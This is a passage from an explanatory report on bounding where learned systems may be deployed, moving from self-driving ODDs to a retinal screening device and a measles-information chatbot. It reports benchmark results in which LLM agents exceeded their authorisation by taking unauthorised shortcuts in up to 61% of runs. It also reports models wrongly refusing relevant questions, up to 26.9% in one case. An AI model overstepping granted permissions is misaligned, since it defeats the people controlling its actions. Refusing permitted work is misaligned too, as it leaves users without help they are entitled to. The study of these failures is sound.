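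*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to a vehicle with an end-to-end driving system. It divides the safety argument into parts on requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and records counterarguments alongside the evidence. A reviewer can use it to trace a claim to its evidence, but not to trace the car's behaviour to its training data.

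Developers rely more on results from driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo combines simulation with structured road trials and starts in a limited area, which it expands when performance meets numerical thresholds. They also describe testing an update in shadow mode, where the new model plans paths on fleet data without controlling the car. Shadow mode can expose obvious errors cheaply, but it is an open-loop test, so it can't show what would have happened after the model's first wrong move.

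Developers can expand an ODD in stages by attributes such as lighting and weather, as well as by geographic area. The developers of the city function could begin in daylight and dry weather, and keep a safety driver in the car on rainy nights until the system had handled 299 independent pedestrian encounters in those conditions without a failure. After each update, they would repeat those encounters before letting the new version drive unsupervised on rainy nights.

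## Bounding the deployment of other learned systems

A car can measure rain, light and speed as it drives. Many other learned systems also need limits on their use, but their developers often have no such attributes to list. In March 2023, Heidy Khlaaf proposed ODDs for AI systems in general, including multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. She made the proposal in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper she wrote for the security company Trail of Bits and posted to a research archive in June 2026.

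### What an assessor fills in

Khlaaf's ODD has five dimensions, and the assessor considers how each could contribute to a hazard. One example is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups, so it may miss cancers on non-white skin. The paper supplies the entries in the middle column below but doesn't specify what evidence should support them. The last column suggests some:

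| Dimension | Entry for the classifier | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health | The stated purpose, and records of how clinics use the product |
| Users and agents | End user | Observation of who takes the photographs and acts on the results |
| Vector (where in the system the hazard arises) | Training data | Counts of training images by skin tone |
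| Protected characteristics | Race | Miss rates by skin tone, with intervals |
| Assets | Data | An inventory of datasets and their origins |

The assessor also records the trigger, the possible effects, and a risk index that combines severity with likelihood, then recalculates the index after each round of mitigations. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical harm that is probable. But the paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, so the B is not based on a calculation. Testing by stratum could allow likelihood to be calculated from the share of cancers that occur on darker skin and the miss rate for those cancers.

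These entries help an assessor find hazards, but they don't set limits. An entry such as "race" has no permitted values, unlike "rain below 2.5 mm/h", which determines when a car must hand over control. Developers could limit the classifier to skin tones on which it performs well, but collecting more data would be better because such a limit would exclude the patients it already serves worst.

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model, because the consequences of a hazard can differ between uses. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) likewise has assessors record the intended application context before they examine reliability.

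### A retinal screening device

IDx-DR searches photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The agency's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits its use to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. The *Indications for Use* from the device's maker, Digital Diagnostics, also excludes people who are pregnant or have symptoms such as blurred vision.

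The software checks image quality itself, but staff have to ask patients about the other conditions. If the device gives no result, staff must retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist. This fallback serves the same purpose as a car's safe stop, but it is much easier to arrange because there is no moving vehicle to control.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary, describes the trial. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, where operators with no experience of photographing eyes received four hours of training. The device and the specialists who graded the reference images both produced results for 819 people:

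| | Device detected disease | Device did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The second row is calculated from the reported specificity. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 173/198, or 87.4%, which is above the 85% target. But the 95% interval, 81.9% to 92.9%, includes the target, so the result is inconclusive under the three-outcome rule for a driving model's weak slices. Specificity was 89.5%, and its whole interval was above the 82.5% target.

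The trial deliberately recruited some people with high blood sugar to find more cases, much as driving developers over-sample heavy rain. Disease is therefore probably less common in an ordinary clinic than the 24% in the trial. As with the heavy-rain tags, the rarer the condition, the smaller the share of positives that are correct:

share of positives that are correct = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

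| Prevalence | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 48% | 1.5% |
| 24% | 73% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 85% | 8.6% |

At 5% prevalence, the clinic refers more than two people without the disease for every one who has it. At 40%, about one in twelve people who test negative has the disease. Prevalence is the counterpart of exposure in driving, but the device's indications do not limit it. *ESR Essentials* (2025), from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends that clinics estimate local prevalence and test AI tools on data that reflect their own patients and imaging methods. The table also uses the same sensitivity at each prevalence, though sensitivity may differ where most cases are milder.

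The trial can't support a claim about every patient group. Only 1.6% of participants, about 13 people, were Asian. At the average rate, about three of them would have had the disease, which is far too few to set a useful bound on the miss rate. The FDA's conditions for such devices do guard against treating related samples as independent, an error familiar from driving. If a study uses several samples from one patient, its statistics must not assume they are independent without justification.

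The attributes a domain names may also miss the largest differences in performance. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) reports how well a lung-cancer model ranks slides, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On slides from one collection, the model scored between 0.870 and 0.884 on three scanners, but on slides from three other sources it scored 0.772, 0.808 and 0.860. A domain that named only the scanner would have missed this larger variation, although the lowest score comes from only 95 slides and has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a systematic review, found that performance often varied between settings or patient groups in studies that tested for it, but that most studies had no clearly independent group of new patients.

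Physical attributes are still useful because developers can measure them and sometimes correct for them. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* (2026) describes a correction for bone measurements across 43 scanner models and six X-ray tube voltages, based on more than 538,000 scans. Evidence can also support adding a scanner to the domain. Innolitics's summary of a mammography tool describes a study of 2,425 exams that tested whether the tool performed as well on images from Siemens scanners as on those from other makes.

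Clinics may still use a device outside its tested conditions. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), a German hospital took 2.3% of its retinal images with a Zeiss camera, and IDx-DR was one of the algorithms that evaluated the images. The American label's camera limit doesn't apply in Germany, but the study suggests that the software didn't enforce it.

Checks after release can reveal such problems if they use a random sample. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google, sampled 4,537 of more than 600,000 patients whom Google's algorithm had screened. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. These figures aren't comparable with IDx-DR's, because severe disease is easier to detect than the milder cases IDx-DR must also find.

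### An assistant that answers questions about measles

A language-model assistant can have an equally narrow purpose without having measurable inputs. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical chatbot for the public during a measles outbreak. Diagnosis, advice for doctors and questions about other diseases are out of scope.

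They start with a broad requirement, that answers must not increase transmission, and break it down into criteria that a reviewer can check in a single answer. For example, if the assistant doesn't know whether someone has been vaccinated, it must ask. Experts weight each criterion by the harm a failure could cause:

coverage = weight of the criteria tested / weight of all criteria

If the vaccination criterion has a weight of 3 and two others each have a weight of 1, testing only the vaccination criterion gives 60% coverage. Hollek and colleagues report the pass rate separately, because an assistant could pass every test while most of its criteria remain untested.

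One prompt is enough to count a criterion as covered, just as one image can fill a cell. In the example, a single question about public transport shows that the assistant fails two criteria, but a single success would not show that it meets them. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 299 independent prompts without a failure, as it would for a detector, and the result applies only to prompts like those in the test.

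There is no agreed list of the ways those prompts should vary. Wiesbrock argues that an ODD needs more general concepts than tree-like structures, and Hollek and colleagues use an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relationships. Their ontology has more than 800 classes for infectious disease, including pathogens, hosts and quarantine. It can be used to rule out impossible scenarios, but it doesn't cover the ways a frightened parent might phrase a question.

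It is unclear, too, where the topic ends. The usual measles vaccine also protects against mumps and rubella. If a parent asks whether it will protect a child from mumps, the criteria as written require the assistant to decline, although the question is about the measles vaccine.

Developers therefore need to measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave language models instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them relevant and off-topic questions. The table applies the English results for four models from that time to 10,000 invented questions, of which 5% are off topic:

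| Model | Relevant questions refused | Off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 2,552 (26.9%) | Fewer than 1 (0.1%) |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36 (0.4%) | 151 (30.3%) |
| GPT-5 | 90 (1.0%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 (0.2%) | 24 (4.9%) |

The Mistral assistant rejected too many relevant questions to be useful, and the Llama assistant accepted too many off-topic ones. The two stronger models did well on both counts. But the test was easy, because the off-topic questions came from academic exams and the researchers kept a relevant question only if all three annotators agreed it was relevant, which removed borderline cases like the mumps question. Several models also did much worse when off-topic questions were worded to look relevant.

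Users choose the questions, so exposure can change quickly after release. Suppose the assistant gives bad answers to 10% of questions about babies too young for the vaccine and to 1% of the rest. If questions about babies make up 2% of the test, the overall rate of bad answers is 1.2%. If an outbreak at a nursery raises their share to 20%, the rate rises to 2.8% without any change to the model. Unlike the weather around a car, users also react to the system, for instance by rewording a question it has refused.

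Developers can put a separate gate in front of the assistant. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes one that needs only examples of in-scope requests and rejects or reroutes out-of-scope ones. The paper warns that such a gate may wrongly reject requests from some groups of users more often than others, so developers should report its errors by group. The gate also can't predict whether the assistant will answer an accepted request correctly.

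A refusal is often a safe response. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a documentation helper in a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, it should refuse or redirect them, and developers should test that it does. But a bare refusal could be dangerous if a parent tells the measles assistant that a baby is struggling to breathe. The assistant has to direct the parent to emergency care, even though diagnosis is outside its domain.

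### What the method needs in order to transfer

| Step | Retinal device | Measles assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Name the conditions | Camera, age, earlier diagnosis | Topics and users, with unclear edges |
| Test by stratum | Possible for groups with enough patients | Possible, but developers choose the strata |
| Bound the errors | For patients like those in the trial | For prompts like those in the test |
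| Report weak regions | By patient group, camera and site | By topic, language and type of user |
| Detect an exit from the domain | Image check and questions to the patient | A model judges the question |
| Respond safely | Retest or refer | Redirect, with special handling of emergencies |

The first four steps also work for any system whose developers can sample realistic inputs and judge the outputs. Developers of an assistant have to draw new samples as users' questions change.

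The last two steps depend on the setting. A car's clock and rain sensor still work when its detector fails, but the measles assistant has no equivalent instrument. If the language model misinterprets a question, it may both wrongly accept it and answer it incorrectly. A separate gate helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the assistant's, as with redundant sensors.

Instructions alone are a weak boundary, particularly for agents, language models that can act through software tools. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents tasks with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs, although in 86% of tasks at least one run completed the task without doing so. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models stayed within scope in 34% to 87% of runs. Both tests put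 agents under pressure to cross the boundary, so these rates don't predict how often agents cross it in ordinary use.

### Whether a general-purpose system can have a stated domain

Khlaaf's main argument for stated domains is that nobody can evaluate a general multimodal model for every conceivable use. If a hospital states that it will use the model only to summarise discharge letters in English, assessors know what to sample and what counts as an error. Staff can also recognise when a colleague uses it for something else.

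The objection is that a stated domain for a general-purpose system will be either too vague to test or too narrow to use. "Human health" covers both the retinal device and the measles assistant, so a test result for the whole category would be weak evidence about either. Adding detail quickly increases the amount of testing. Khlaaf's baseline lists 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs. At 299 prompts per pair, the total is about 97,000. A computer can send those easily, but an expert who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 3,200 hours. Even then, "law" paired with "age" wouldn't specify which legal questions to ask. At the other extreme, few people would want a general assistant that refused every request its developers hadn't listed.

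Narrow domains are usable for products with one purpose. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026) reports that the FDA's list contained 1,430 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025. The objection is therefore much stronger against a domain for the general model than against one for a particular deployment. A hospital can state how it will use a model and test it for that use, even though it can't inspect the undisclosed pretraining data.

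For an assistant that accepts any request, limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on topics. A hospital can let the assistant read appointment times without giving it access to prescriptions, and ordinary access controls will enforce that limit whatever the user types. Access controls can't stop the assistant from giving bad medical advice, so the hospital still has to test its answers to the questions patients ask.
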